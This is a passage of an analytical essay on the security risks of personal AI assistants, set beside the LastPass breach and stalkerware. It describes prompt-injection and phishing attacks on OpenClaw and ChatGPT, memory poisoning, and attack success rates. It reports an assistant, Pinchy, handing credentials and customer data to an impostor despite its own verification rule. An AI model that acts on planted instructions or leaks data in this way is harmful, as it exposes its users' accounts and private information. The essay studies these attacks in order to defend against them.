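TRM Labs' *TRM Traces Stolen Crypto from 2022 LastPass Breach* follows more than $35 million stolen from LastPass users' crypto wallets. TRM, a blockchain analysis firm, traced about $28 million through late 2024 and early 2025 and another $7 million in a wave it identified in September 2025. One exchange was still receiving the proceeds that October, more than three years after the breach. TRM thinks its total is probably only a fraction of the losses. An investigator known as ZachXBT counted $12.38 million stolen from LastPass users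 on 16 and 17 December 2024, according to ITPro's *LastPass hit with ICO fine after 2022 data breach*. Those days fall inside TRM's first period, so the two figures probably overlap.

The ICO reached a different finding. In December 2025 it announced a fine of £1,228,283, less than half the £2.7 million it had first proposed. It fined LastPass for letting senior staff open their work vaults on personal devices and link them to their personal vaults, not for any fault in the encryption. According to the penalty notice, the ICO had seen no evidence that thieves had read any vault in unencrypted form, and it left the stolen vaults out when it judged how serious the breach was. Its short summary, *LastPass UK Ltd* (2025), is more definite, stating that the vaults' contents were "encrypted at all times, even after exfiltration".

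The summary goes further than the evidence allows. A thief who guesses a master password does so on his own machine, so LastPass's logs don't record it. The ICO relied largely on the company's letters, and would have found no sign of opened vaults whether thieves had opened none or ten thousand. Its finding is good evidence that the vaults were encrypted when they left Amazon's storage, but hardly any evidence about what happened to them in 2024.

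TRM's evidence comes from the blockchain, a public record of payments that can show when a wallet was emptied and where the money went, but not how the thieves got the keys. The thieves tried to hide the trail with Wasabi, software that merges many people's payments into one transaction so that outsiders can't match senders to recipients. TRM looked at whole groups of deposits and withdrawals, and found one group of withdrawals whose total and timing matched the thieves' deposits too closely for coincidence to be likely. It also found the same habits across the thefts, such as loading stolen keys into the same wallet software. This makes it likely that one set of people was behind the thefts, working with Russian criminal services. Cryptex, one of the exchanges involved, was already under US sanctions for handling more than $51 million in criminal funds (The Hacker News, 2025).

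Payment records do not show how a thief learned a key. The victim might have lost it to phishing or malware, or stored it in another account that was compromised. TRM's report explains the laundering but does not show how it tied each wallet to a LastPass vault, and it acknowledges that nobody can yet say for certain who broke into LastPass. Evidence that a victim had kept a seed phrase only in LastPass would help supply the missing link, and evidence from many such victims would be stronger.

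Still, thieves probably opened some vaults. They had the files, years to work on them, and a list of websites showing which vaults held cryptocurrency accounts, and some customers had weak passwords and few hashing rounds. The thefts have come in waves over several years, as they would if thieves were slowly guessing passwords.

The ICO's figure of 1.6 million counts UK people whose contact details or other data the thieves could read. It covers only personal and family accounts, because employers are legally responsible for the accounts they give their staff. Thieves also took the vaults of 1,216,107 of those people. TRM's figures of about 30 million vaults and more than 25 million users at risk are worldwide. Nobody has counted the people who lost money, but if each victim had lost only $1,000, TRM's $35 million would mean 35,000 victims, or about one in 700 of the people at risk. The true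 number of thefts may be several times higher and still leave most customers without a known financial loss. The breach exposed every customer's vault, but only a small share of customers seem to have lost money, which keeps the risk of storing everything together lower in the previous section's calculation.

### When an attacker controls the server

The 2022 thieves only copied files. Someone who took over the company's live servers could do more, because the app on a user's device gets instructions from those servers. Palant described this as the worst case within days of news about the vault theft. In *Zero Knowledge (About) Encryption*, Scarlata, Torrisi and colleagues (2026) tested this scenario on Bitwarden, LastPass and Dashlane, which together have more than 60 million users.

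The researchers, from ETH Zurich and the Università della Svizzera italiana, read the companies' technical papers and code, looking for places where an app trusts the server without checking. They then wrote hostile servers to try each attack on the real apps. They found 12 attacks on Bitwarden, 7 on LastPass and 6 on Dashlane, and most let the attacker recover passwords.

One of the attacks on LastPass exploited a feature that lets a company's administrators reset an employee's forgotten master password. When a user logged in through the browser extension, the extension requested a list of administrators from the server and sent back the user's vault key, encrypted so that only those administrators could read it. The extension could not verify the list, so a hostile server could add itself and obtain the key to the whole vault. The extension followed this procedure for all users, including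 those whose accounts had no administrator.

Another attack used the icons LastPass shows beside each saved site. To fetch an icon, the app decrypted the site's web address and sent it to LastPass's server. But nothing tied an encrypted item to its place in the vault, so a hostile server could replace the encrypted address with the encrypted password. The app would then decrypt the password and send it to the attacker as if it were the address.

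A third undid the protection from the rounds. The app asked the server how many rounds to use, and a hostile server could reply with the lowest number the app accepted, which cut the total from 600,001 to 3. The attacker could then guess the user's master password 200,000 times faster. By the formula above, a password of three random words would take about 80 seconds to guess instead of six months.

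These attacks require an intruder with lasting control of the servers, and some also require the user to do something, such as share a password or join an organisation. One attack on Dashlane would take more than 126 days at its normal pace. The researchers tested only some of each company's apps and don't claim to have found every flaw. They think most users are unlikely to be targets, but people of interest to a government might be. They could not rule out that intelligence agencies already knew of these weaknesses.

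The companies thanked the researchers but took issue with their severity ratings. Rasmussen (2026), writing for LastPass in *Protecting Customers*, said the company had fixed the picture attack, would stop servers from lowering the rounds in March 2026, and would later strengthen its checks on administrators and sharing. He saw no sign that anyone had used the attacks. LastPass also told reporters that its view of the risk "may not fully align" with the researchers' ratings (Infosecurity Magazine, *Vulnerabilities in Password Managers Allow Hackers to View and Change Passwords*).

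Bitwarden's *Security through transparency* calls a server takeover hypothetical and claims that no password manager has ever suffered one. Bitwarden says it has "addressed" every issue, but by its own count it fixed or is fixing seven and accepted three as design decisions. Scarlata and colleagues report that its app now refuses fewer than 5,000 rounds of password hashing, which still lets a hostile server make guessing 120 times faster than under the default setting. Dashlane released a fix in November 2025 for a flaw that could have weakened its encryption. The researchers wrote that it had no plans to fix two others. One concerns how an app verifies that a key belongs to the person a user is sharing with, which Dashlane called an industry-wide problem in ITPro's *Researchers called on LastPass, Dashlane, and Bitwarden to up defenses*.

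The researchers also found three attacks on 1Password, according to Help Net Security's *Design weaknesses in major password managers enable vault attacks, researchers say*. DePriest and Hall (2026), in *Zero knowledge vs. a malicious server*, reply that 1Password had already acknowledged the underlying weakness in its own technical paper, which is again that users cannot verify each other's keys. 1Password has a defence that LastPass lacked in 2022. It combines the master password with a long random Secret Key that stays on the user's devices, so a thief who copies the vaults from the server can't open them by guessing master passwords, however weak they are.

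As Bitwarden says, stealing data is much more common than taking over a company's servers. But a takeover is plausible, since the LastPass intruder had working keys to the company's cloud storage for over a month before anyone there noticed. Password managers protect users fairly well against a thief who copies the company's files, but less well against one who controls the service, and the companies are still fixing that weakness.

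### A locked vault and a readable memory

A password manager can keep its customers' data locked because it never needs to know what the data means. It stores the vault and hands it back, and the decrypting happens on the customer's device. (Not every service works like this. Scarlata and colleagues point out that Google's password manager, one of the most widely used, offers such encryption only to people who switch it on.)

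An AI assistant has to be able to read its user's data, so no AI model could have checked Colleen's fake bank email against records it couldn't decrypt. Muse and dots also work overnight, when nobody is there to type a master password, so the provider's systems must be able to unlock the data without the user. The provider can still encrypt what it stores, but it holds the key, as LastPass held the key to its backups.

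The 2022 LastPass breach shows how much that matters, because the thieves took both kinds of data from the same backups. Once they had LastPass's own key, they could read everything it protected. They had to attack the data protected by customers' keys one customer at a time, and they probably never decrypted the data of anyone with a strong master password. An assistant's memory is the first kind of data. If a thief reached it as the LastPass thieves did, through an engineer's home computer and then the backups, Colleen could not have protected herself by choosing a better password.

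Recovery is different too. If thieves copied Colleen's password vault, she could spend a weekend changing her passwords, which would make the stolen ones useless. Someone who had stored a seed phrase could move the coins to a new wallet. Assistants even have an advantage here, because they mostly hold access tokens, and Google or her clinic could cancel every stolen token it had issued in a day without waiting for millions of customers to act. LastPass could not cancel the passwords in its vaults.

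Nobody can cancel the information the assistant stores. Some of it goes out of date, such as where her daughter will be on Friday. The note about the flat is dangerous until she has moved out, or for longer if Neil is vindictive, and the blood test result could matter for decades. Deleting old memories reduces what the next thief can take but doesn't affect copies already stolen.

LastPass's customers experienced this on a small scale when the breach exposed their lists of websites, which the company had left unencrypted. According to Palant, LastPass played down the leak by claiming that web addresses were not sensitive. But a list of someone's accounts can include a clinic, a dating site or a divorce lawyer's client page, and changing the passwords does not hide that the person had accounts there. This harm would not appear on a blockchain, as cryptocurrency thefts do, so nobody has a figure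 for it.

A thief can also get in without breaching the provider. Anyone with the engineer's password could open his vault, and anyone who can log in as an assistant's owner or slip it instructions can likewise use the assistant. If malware copies an OpenClaw owner's folder of keys and notes, the thief may not have to guess a password.

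## Hijacking or copying an AI assistant

A thief can copy an assistant's files and keys, or he can hijack the assistant, usually by getting it to read text that contains his instructions. A copy is a snapshot, and its keys stop working once the owner replaces them, whereas a hijacked assistant gives him live access to mail, calendars and accounts for as long as it follows his instructions. Criminals have copied at least one OpenClaw owner's assistant. Most of the evidence on hijacking comes from researchers attacking accounts they had set up themselves.

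### An OpenClaw folder among stolen files

Infostealers are malware that copies passwords, tokens and files from a computer and sends them to criminals. In February 2026 Hudson Rock, a company that tracks them, described an infected computer whose stolen files included its owner's OpenClaw folder. Hudson Rock's chief technology officer, Alon Gal, told The Hacker News that the malware was probably a variant of Vidar, an off-the-shelf infostealer that dates from 2018.

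The malware searched the disk for file types and folder names that often indicate secrets. It had no component built for OpenClaw, and Hudson Rock says it took the assistant's files inadvertently. But the company also gives ".openclaw" as an example of the folder names the malware looked for. If that name was on the list, the theft was less accidental than the company suggests.

One stolen file held OpenClaw's settings, including the owner's email address and a gateway token. The gateway receives messages for the assistant, and the token shows that the sender is authorized. A thief with the token could hijack the assistant without tricking the model, by sending it orders from his own computer, but only if the owner's machine accepts connections from the internet. SecurityScorecard, a security-ratings firm, found hundreds of thousands of OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet, according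 to The Hacker News. Hudson Rock doesn't say whether this victim's was one of them.

A second file held the private key that the owner's device uses to sign its messages to OpenClaw. A thief with this key could pose as that device. Hudson Rock thinks the thief might then get past a check that admits only trusted devices, and reach encrypted logs or cloud services paired with the assistant.

The file soul.md is a plain-text description of how the assistant should behave. This owner's version included an instruction to be "bold with internal actions" such as reading and organising. The file gives no access to anything, but a thief can learn from it how much the assistant does without asking. The malware also took the memory files, which Hudson Rock says "likely" contain daily logs, private messages and upcoming events. The company seems to have inferred this from soul.md, since an assistant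 told to read boldly would probably have taken a lot of notes. It published no memory entries.

Hudson Rock also analyzed the files with its own AI system, Enki, and predicted that a thief could combine them into a "total compromise" of the victim's digital identity. The company did not report anyone using the token, signing a message with the key or taking any money. Its findings do show that ordinary malware can steal an assistant's keys and notes in one pass. Unlike the LastPass vaults, these files usually have no master password to guess, so malware running on the owner's account can read them as easily as OpenClaw does.

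Muse and dots keep their files in the provider's cloud, so an infostealer on Colleen's laptop would not find them there. It could still copy the browser cookie that keeps her logged in to ChatGPT. Until that login expired, a thief might be able to use her assistant as if he were Colleen.

OpenClaw's popularity has also given criminals a new way to infect people. Owners extend the assistant with "skills", add-ons downloaded from a public registry called ClawHub. The Hacker News reported that after the project's maintainers arranged for the scanning service VirusTotal to check uploads, criminals began publishing skills that contained no malware but lured owners to lookalike OpenClaw websites that did. An owner who fell for one could pick up an infostealer.

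### Why an assistant follows instructions in its reading

Hijacking by prompt injection requires no malware, because it exploits the way language models take in text. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Assistant to Double Agent*, describe an assistant's behaviour with a short formula:

π(a | o)

Here a is the assistant's next action, such as writing a reply or using a tool, and π gives the probability of each possible action. The o is everything the model has in front of it at that moment: the user's request, any web pages or emails it has opened, the results of the tools it has used, and whatever it has retrieved from memory. The model chooses its action based on all of this, with no separate input for commands.

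Databases used to have a similar problem. Attackers typed database commands into web forms, and badly written sites ran them. Programmers largely solved this by sending the command and the customer's input separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. A language model receives both in a single input. Developers can put markers around an email and train the model to ignore commands inside them, but the markers are also text, and the training makes the model less likely to obey those commands without ruling it out.

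Even perfect markers would leave a second problem, because users often want the assistant to act on what it reads. If Colleen's insurer emails to ask for two more photos of the roof, she would want the assistant to send them, but not if the same email came from a thief posing as the insurer. An assistant that ignored every emailed request would be safe from this trick but not very useful. OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams and social engineering and considers it "unlikely to ever be fully solved", according to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026).

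Varonis' *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026) distinguishes prompt injection from "agent phishing", in which the attacker sends a believable request and the assistant complies without checking who sent it. Varonis, a data-security company, argues that the two need different defences, because a filter that looks for hidden commands will miss a polite email from a fake colleague. It adds that both attacks depend on the assistant being able to see private data, read material from strangers and send messages out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", and Colleen's assistant has it.

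### From one email to leaked credentials

Varonis set up an OpenClaw assistant named Pinchy to manage a Gmail inbox full of invented but realistic business mail. Varonis then tested the assistant in four phishing scenarios, using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the underlying models and two sets of standing instructions, one generic and one strict.

In the first scenario, Pinchy received an email from an outside Gmail account. The sender claimed to be Dan, the team leader, and to need access to a company test system during an emergency. Pinchy searched the mailbox, found the credentials and sent them to that account in plain text. The attacker then had database logins, keys to the company's Amazon cloud services and the means to log in to its servers remotely.

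Pinchy failed under both sets of instructions, even though the strict set told it to verify people's identities before acting on sensitive requests. Varonis later found an acknowledgement in the model's reasoning that Pinchy had broken this rule. Nothing outside the model enforced it. The rule was only text in the model's input, and the apparent emergency outweighed it. No separate program checked whether the inbox had written to that address before, and nobody had to approve the message. Varonis recommends adding both checks and restricting what the assistant can search when a stranger's email has started the task.

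The second scenario was a routine request for a customer list. Pinchy sent an outsider the contact details and contract dates of 247 business customers, along with revenue figures totaling about $1.28 million a month. Both sets of instructions again failed to prevent the disclosure.

Pinchy did better against technical tricks. In the third scenario, an email offered a gift card through a fake website. With the generic instructions, Pinchy opened the site, filled in made-up login details and recognised the scam only after the site rejected them. With the strict instructions, it refused immediately. In the fourth, a malicious app disguised as a timesheet service asked for access through Google's real permission page. Pinchy looked up where the app would send the user next, judged the destination suspicious and stopped.

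Varonis reports only the outcome of each scenario, so its tests are better evidence of how assistants fail than of how often. It says extra instructions about email safety "measurably reduced" the failures but doesn't publish the measurements, and it sells products that address the problem. The pattern still makes sense, because anyone can spot a suspicious web address by inspecting it, but you have to know Dan a little to know that he never asks for passwords by email. A household assistant might get a message from a new address, signed with Colleen's sister's name, asking what time her niece finishes at the dentist on Friday.

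### A leak between ChatGPT accounts

Hosted assistants have barriers that Pinchy lacked, including restrictions on where the software can send data. Alexey Bukhteyev of Check Point Research, the research arm of a security company, found a way around one of these barriers in ChatGPT and described it in *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox* on 8 September 2026.

ChatGPT runs code for users in containers, which are sealed workspaces that cannot contact other users' containers or reach the open internet. When containers needed extra software, OpenAI supplied it through an internal store. Any container could attach notes to items in the store, and any other container could read them. Check Point's researchers called this a "shared clipboard", according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*.

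The attacker had to get an instruction into the victim's ChatGPT session, for example through a shared conversation that the victim opened. The next time the victim asked an ordinary question, ChatGPT answered it and also carried out a task the attacker had left in the store. In the demonstration, ChatGPT read email from the victim's connected Gmail account and left the contents where the attacker's session could collect them. The attacker didn't need the victim's password or their own server.

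According to medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026), the victim's only warning was a label beside the answer, shown after ChatGPT had already read the mail. The containers were not fully separate, and the session could read the mailbox without asking first. OpenAI has shut down the store involved. eSecurity Planet recommends the "Always ask" setting, which requires the user's approval before a connected app acts. Check Point showed that the attack could work, but the press accounts give no success rate.

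OpenAI has closed several leaks of this kind. In 2025 the security company Radware demonstrated ShadowLeak, in which a single email with hidden instructions caused ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to send private Gmail data to an outside server. The transfer took place inside OpenAI's cloud, where security software on the victim's computer could not detect it (The Decoder, *ChatGPT's Deep Research mode let attackers steal Gmail data with hidden instructions*). OpenAI told Radware that it had fixed the flaw on 3 September 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2025). Radware then found further leaks, which it named ZombieAgent, and OpenAI patched them that December. In February 2026 OpenAI closed another hidden route, discovered by Check Point, that could have exposed users' messages and uploaded files (The Hacker News, 2026).

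That makes at least four repairs in about a year. The ones with published details mostly closed a way for data to get out, which helps because a hijacked assistant that cannot send anything can leak very little. They did not stop the model from following a stranger's instructions, so a researcher who finds another way to get data out could hijack the assistant with much the same kind of trick.

### Attack success rates

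Wang and colleagues, from Xidian University and China Unicom, ran the most systematic test of OpenClaw. They collected 131 skills from its public registry that could do damage if misused, including 22 for sending messages, 18 for handling money and 20 for exporting data. In each trial, the user made a harmless request, and the result of the assistant's first step contained a planted instruction to use one of the risky skills. The attack succeeded if the assistant used that skill in its second step. They tried five styles of planted instruction, and a combination of techniques worked best on all three models.

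They also tested two simple defences. One puts markers around inputs to separate trusted from untrusted text, and the other surrounds the prompt with protective instructions. The table shows how often the combined attack succeeded.

| Model running OpenClaw | No defence | Markers around inputs | Protective instructions around the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.8% | 33.5% | 22.0% |
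| GPT-4o-mini | 61.9% | 30.4% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.7% | 25.9% | 17.1% |

The assistant used a skill in at least 93.8% of trials regardless of the attack or defence, so the attacks mostly changed which skill it chose. A hijacked assistant would appear to be working normally to a user glancing at the screen.

These percentages overstate the danger to someone using an assistant in late 2026. All three models date from 2024, and developers have since trained newer ones to resist injection. The test also counted an attack as successful once the assistant called the risky skill, but a real theft would still have to get past any approval prompt and deliver the money or data to the thief. However, the attackers used fixed styles of instruction, while a criminal can keep adjusting his until one works.

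In a public contest in 2026, by contrast, about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts to get an AI assistant to reveal a secret by emailing it, and none succeeded. Fernando Irarrázaval had set up the assistant using OpenClaw and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. His standing instructions, only a few lines long, prohibited it from doing certain things because of an email, such as revealing credentials, running commands or changing its own files. Willison (2026) wrote on his blog that the result matched his impression that AI companies' training against injection is working. He still wouldn't use such an assistant where an attack could do irreversible damage.

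The arithmetic supports his caution. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 6,000 failures would put that chance below 0.05%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a criminal who sent a million emails could still hijack up to 500 assistants. The contestants' attempts also varied in quality. Many people presumably tried something obvious, and a patient attacker with his own copy of the assistant could do better than the average contestant.

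Both Irarrázaval and Varonis gave an OpenClaw assistant written rules and sent it hostile email, but only Varonis got the credentials. The models differed, and Anthropic's may have been harder to fool. The rules also differed. Irarrázaval's rule was absolute: no email could justify revealing a credential. Varonis' strict instructions let its assistant, Pinchy, share sensitive information after verifying who was asking, and the attacker exploited the judgement this required. The tests don't show how much each difference mattered. A personal assistant also can't follow only absolute rules, because its job includes tasks such as sending the user's documents to an insurer.

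The choice of model matters, though. In the inbox tests by Tan, Li and Zhao described earlier, tailored phishing emails hardly affected Claude Sonnet 5 but fooled Qwen3.7-Plus almost every time. Both are far newer than the models Wang and colleagues used, so a recent release date alone doesn't guarantee resistance to phishing. OpenClaw owners choose their own model and may choose a cheap one, while Muse and dots users get whichever model the company provides.

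### Planted memories

An injected instruction normally lasts only for the task in which the assistant read it, because the next task starts with fresh text that doesn't include the malicious email. But if the attacker can get the assistant to save a note to memory, the assistant may retrieve it days later during an unrelated task, mixed in with genuine facts about the user. In the formula above, the attacker has then added something to o without sending anything new.

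A planted note can do harm without containing a command. Suppose an email had caused Colleen's assistant to save the scammer's phone number as her bank's. When the fake bank alert arrived, the assistant would find that the number in it matched the one in its memory. It might still notice that the $2,400 payment was missing from her account, but one of the two checks that protected her would now make the alert seem genuine.

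OpenClaw's half-hourly timer makes this worse, because the assistant could go on acting on a planted note until morning while its owner sleeps.

Wang and colleagues tested how easily an attacker can change or extract OpenClaw's memories, using 40 cases for each type of attack. Without defences, they altered a specified entry in long-term memory in 60% to 72% of attempts, depending on the model. Instructions forbidding harmful actions reduced that to 17% to 20%. Without defences, they got the assistant to reveal a long-term memory in 54% to 63% of attempts, compared with 34% to 41% for a short-term memory.

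In the editing tests, the attacker typed his request straight to the assistant. That represents a thief holding the gateway token, or a person at the owner's keyboard, better than it represents a stranger sending email. Wang and colleagues' definition of a successful attack includes harm that occurs after the attacker has stopped sending anything, but their memory results count only whether the note changed in OpenClaw's files. For a lasting hijack, the assistant must also retrieve the note later and act on it, so the chance of success is the product of all three probabilities. If each were 70%, about a third of attempts would work.

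ChatGPT has had memory flaws as well. It can create, edit and delete its own stored memories, and Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes an attack that could spread and keep stealing data after the first hijack. Tenable's *HackedGPT* lists seven ChatGPT flaws and attack techniques, including ways to extract users' memories and make an attack persist. The researchers reported these problems so that OpenAI could fix them. A fix stops attackers from planting new memories in the same way but wouldn't necessarily remove those already planted.

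Cleaning up is easier with OpenClaw than with a dot. OpenClaw's owner can open the memory files and delete a wrong phone number, if she thinks to look for it. A dot's user would have to delete the whole dot and lose everything useful it had learned.

### How often capture happens

Reports of actual losses are much rarer than demonstrations. Radware saw no evidence that anyone had used ShadowLeak, and The Hacker News reported the same about the hidden route that OpenAI closed in February 2026. Hudson Rock found that criminals had a real person's assistant files but did not report what the criminals did with them. OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, states that thefts occurred before the patch. However, an AI system wrote that summary, and it is too little evidence for counting victims.

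Criminals' use of AI agents, by contrast, is growing quickly. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors have reported attacks using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that security teams originally built to test their own defences. The attackers run them on cheap open models or buy access from illegal resellers. The agency says the attackers are exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that the tools make them faster and more persistent at lower cost but give them no new abilities.

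These agents belong to the attackers, who use them to break into organisations. Martin's report doesn't mention anyone hijacking a victim's personal assistant, and the agency's blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), gives its advice to organisations. The rise therefore doesn't measure how often people like Colleen lose control of an assistant.

The trend could still raise her risk. Someone with a cheap agent could search for exposed OpenClaw installations all day, or write a different email for each target, which used to take too much work to be worth doing for an ordinary victim. The illegal resellers also need stolen accounts, and an OpenClaw folder may contain keys to paid AI models, so a thief could profit from stealing it without reading any of the memories. The cyber agency makes neither connection, and both are guesses about where the market might go.

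Known victims may be scarce partly because hijacking is hard to notice. In the ShadowLeak and shared-store attacks, the user saw little or nothing unusual. A person whose emails leaked that way might get a convincing scam call two months later and never connect the two. Providers have better records than their users, but they would need to know what to search for, and they have little reason to publicise what they find.

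Even so, secrecy can hide only so many captures. At the 1.0% yearly break-even rate in Colleen's calculation, which allows for the harm from combined data, a million users with connected accounts would suffer 10,000 captures a year. If even a tenth of those led to missing money or a hijacked email account, a thousand people would be complaining to their banks, the provider and journalists. For hosted assistants, then, the yearly chance of a capture by strangers that costs the user money is probably well below 1% at present. This argument is much weaker for silent reading of mail and memories, because victims would see nothing to complain about. It also relies on a period when few people had such assistants, and Muse and dots are only months old.

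This is less reassuring for an OpenClaw owner. Her keys and notes sit on a disk that ordinary malware already searches, and her security depends on settings she chose herself. If her machine accepts connections from the internet and she installs skills from strangers, the chance that her assistant is hijacked or copied could easily exceed 1% a year, though apparently nobody has measured it.

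## Stalkerware, shared devices and access gained by threats

Neil could get into Colleen's assistant without malware or hidden instructions, because he knows the passcode to her phone. Nothing so far suggests he is dangerous, but suppose from here on that he is controlling. That makes him an intimate adversary, an attacker who lives with or knows the victim and can often unlock the device or demand the password. Locks built to keep strangers out do little against such an attacker. The attacker's fingerprint may already be registered on the victim's phone, as Yang, Liu and colleagues point out in *Towards On-Device Evidence Gathering for Intimate Partner Infiltration* (2026). If it isn't, the attacker can guess the passcode or insist on being told it.

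### Partners who use the ordinary screen

In *A Stalker's Paradise* (2018), Freed, Palmer and colleagues give the most detailed early account of how such partners operate. Working with the New York City mayor's office, they held 11 focus groups with 39 women who had survived partner violence and interviewed 50 professionals who help survivors, including social workers, lawyers and police officers. They sorted about 1,000 pages of transcripts by the kind of attack each person described.

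Most of the attacks took no technical skill. Freed and colleagues call the typical attacker a "UI-bound adversary" (UI means user interface). He logs in with the right password and uses only the menus and buttons that the owner would use. Security software looks for break-ins, so it can miss him.

The abuser often owns the victim's phone. Twenty participants described abusers who had bought the victim's device, and 27 described abusers who controlled her accounts, often through a family mobile plan. One survivor could not get her phone company to change the name on her number because her husband had signed the contract. Twenty-eight participants said victims had willingly shared passwords as a sign of trust while the relationship was good, and some abusers later demanded new ones with threats such as "give me your password or get out of my house." A partner also knows the answers to most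 security questions, which helps explain why 26 participants reported abusers getting into accounts remotely.

These counts show how many people raised a subject, not what share of victims face each attack. All the survivors were women, and all but one had moved away from the abuser. The interviews also took place years before anyone sold a personal AI assistant. But the attacks depended on who held the password and who paid the bill, which an assistant doesn't change.

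### What stalkerware collects

A partner who wants to watch someone continuously can install stalkerware, which secretly copies what is on the person's phone to the seller's servers so that he can read it on a web page. Jadhav, Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Thwart Me If You Can*, analyzed 8,421 samples of Android stalkerware collected up to December 2022. About 91% could track location, 70% could read text messages, 54% could copy call records and 42% could read the calendar. About 43% took regular screenshots, which expose encrypted messages in the way Signal fears AI assistants will. About 12% could send an alert when the phone entered or left a chosen area, such as the streets around a women's shelter.

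Google has banned these apps from its store since 2020, so many buyers download them from the seller's website while holding the victim's phone. The apps often include instructions for granting permissions and turning off warnings. Some abusers give the victim a phone with the software already installed. On average, only 29% of the roughly 60 antivirus engines that Jadhav and colleagues consulted flagged a given sample. Their samples include many versions of the same apps, so the percentages reflect what sellers offer better than what victims typically face. The samples also predate Android 14, which tightened control over the accessibility features that some of these apps exploit.

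Nobody has a good count of victims. Kaspersky, an antivirus company, reported about 31,000 people affected in 2023, but it can only count phones that run its products. Victims themselves are often unsure whether they are being spied on. In the New York study, 15 participants suspected spyware and only three knew of a confirmed case. Security journalist Zack Whittaker, in *I've investigated 'stalkerware' for five years. Here's what I've learned*, estimates that millions of people use stalkerware every day, based partly on customer databases that hackers and anonymous sources have sent him.

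### The same data stolen twice

Those databases exist because stalkerware companies protect their servers badly. Whittaker counts at least 26 such companies that have been hacked or have leaked data since 2017. The table gives four recent cases.

| Apps | When it became known | Customer records exposed | Victims' data exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocospy, Spyic and Spyzie | February 2025 | about 3.2 million email addresses | messages, photos and locations, from an unknown number of phones |
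| SpyX and two clones | March 2025 | 1.97 million accounts | about 17,000 iCloud logins |
| Catwatchful | mid-2025 | about 62,000 logins | data from about 26,000 phones |
| uMobix, Geofinder and Peekviewer | February 2026 | 536,000 purchase records | none reported |

The figure for the first group comes from Malwarebytes' *Stalkerware apps go dark after data breach* (2025), which also reports that the company behind the apps later took its services offline without explanation. Have I Been Pwned's *Spyzie Data Breach* and *Spyic Data Breach* attribute about 519,000 of the addresses to Spyzie and about 876,000 to Spyic. The 2026 leak exposed the buyers and came from a hacktivist who broke into a seller's website, according to TechRadar's *Huge stalkerware data breach sees 500,000 records leaked by hacktivists*.

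Catwatchful shows most clearly how stalkerware can give a thief the same access as the abuser. SecurityWeek reported that its makers sold it as a parental control app while advertising that nobody could detect it. In *taking over 60k spyware user accounts*, the researcher Eric Daigle describes installing it on a test phone and finding that he could take a photo or record sound remotely, almost instantly, with no visible sign on the phone. Its website also ran database commands typed in by outsiders, and the database stored customers' passwords unencrypted (Have I Been Pwned's *Catwatchful Data Breach* dates the leak to June 2025). With a customer's password, a thief could open the same control panel and see the same phone.

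*A flaw in Catwatchful spyware exposed logins of +62,000 users* (Paganini, 2025) is a rare report that gives both the number of customers and the number of victims' phones. Catwatchful had more than two accounts for every phone, so stalkerware sellers probably have fewer victims than customers. At the same ratio, the 3.2 million customers of Cocospy and its sibling apps would mean about 1.3 million phones, though one small company is a weak basis for that estimate.

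A watcher may not need to touch the victim's phone. The files leaked from SpyX included what were probably victims' own iCloud usernames and passwords, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Parental-control app SpyX suffers data breach exposing 2 million users*. Anyone with a working login could read the backups that an iPhone sends to Apple. Certo Software's *Apple and Android Users Caught in SpyX Spyware Leak* puts the number of logins at about 17,000, but reports that Apple found fewer than 250 affected accounts and secured them. Many of the passwords may have been out of date.

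The victims had little chance of learning about these leaks. The SpyX breach happened in June 2024, but Have I Been Pwned did not list it until the following March (*SpyX Data Breach*, 2025). The site lets people check whether their email address was in a breach, and the addresses in these leaks mostly belonged to the software's customers. A husband who had bought the software could therefore learn of the leak, while his wife would not know the data existed.

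A partner who has a woman's login to her AI assistant doesn't need stalkerware to monitor her, because the assistant's memory is stored on a server and summarises her life. He can also ask the assistant questions about her. Meta and OpenAI have far more to spend on security than a stalkerware seller, so it is much less likely that someone else will then steal her data from their servers.

### What Neil could ask the assistant

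If Neil picks up Colleen's phone while she is in the shower, he can open her email and scroll. But she gets about 31 emails a night, or more than 11,000 a year, so in ten minutes he would see a tiny fraction of them and have to guess what to search for. Her bank and clinic apps might also require a login he doesn't have. Her assistant has already read the email and has standing access to the bank and the clinic. He could ask it, "What have I been planning this month?" and it could answer with the flat, the rent limit and the second blood test in one paragraph.

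Abusive partners have long done most of what such a partner might want to do after gaining access to an assistant. The middle column of the table below comes from Freed and colleagues. The last column is inference, since there seems to be no published account of a partner using someone's personal AI assistant this way.

| Aim | What abusive partners have done | What an unlocked assistant could add |
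|---|---|---|
| Learn her secrets | Read her phone while she was not looking (at least 16 participants) | A summary of months of mail, spending and health records |
| Follow her | Used location services such as Find My Phone (47 participants) | Where she will be next, from bookings and the calendar |
| Destroy evidence | Deleted records of the abuse (9 survivors) | A search for every mention of him, followed by deletion |
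| Cut her off | Posed as her to prospective employers and to friends | Messages in her own style, sent from her own accounts |

Colleen's earlier calculation used a guess for q, the yearly chance of capture. With Neil, she may know that he checks her phone every week, which makes q practically 100%. Most of the $10,000 then drops out of the calculation, since he could already reach it through her email. That leaves the extra harm from the assistant's summaries and its power to act. If the assistant saves her $150 a year in fraud and Neil reads it all year, it is worth keeping only if that extra harm is less than $150. She could lose more than that if Neil deleted a single reply from a landlord.

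An average risk is little use to any one person. Yang and colleagues cite figures showing that 47% of women and 44% of men in the United States experience some form of partner violence in their lives, but the danger from an assistant is close to nil for someone who lives alone and close to certain for someone whose partner inspects her phone every night. People often set up their accounts and share their passcodes long before they know which group they belong to.

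### A log that both of them can read

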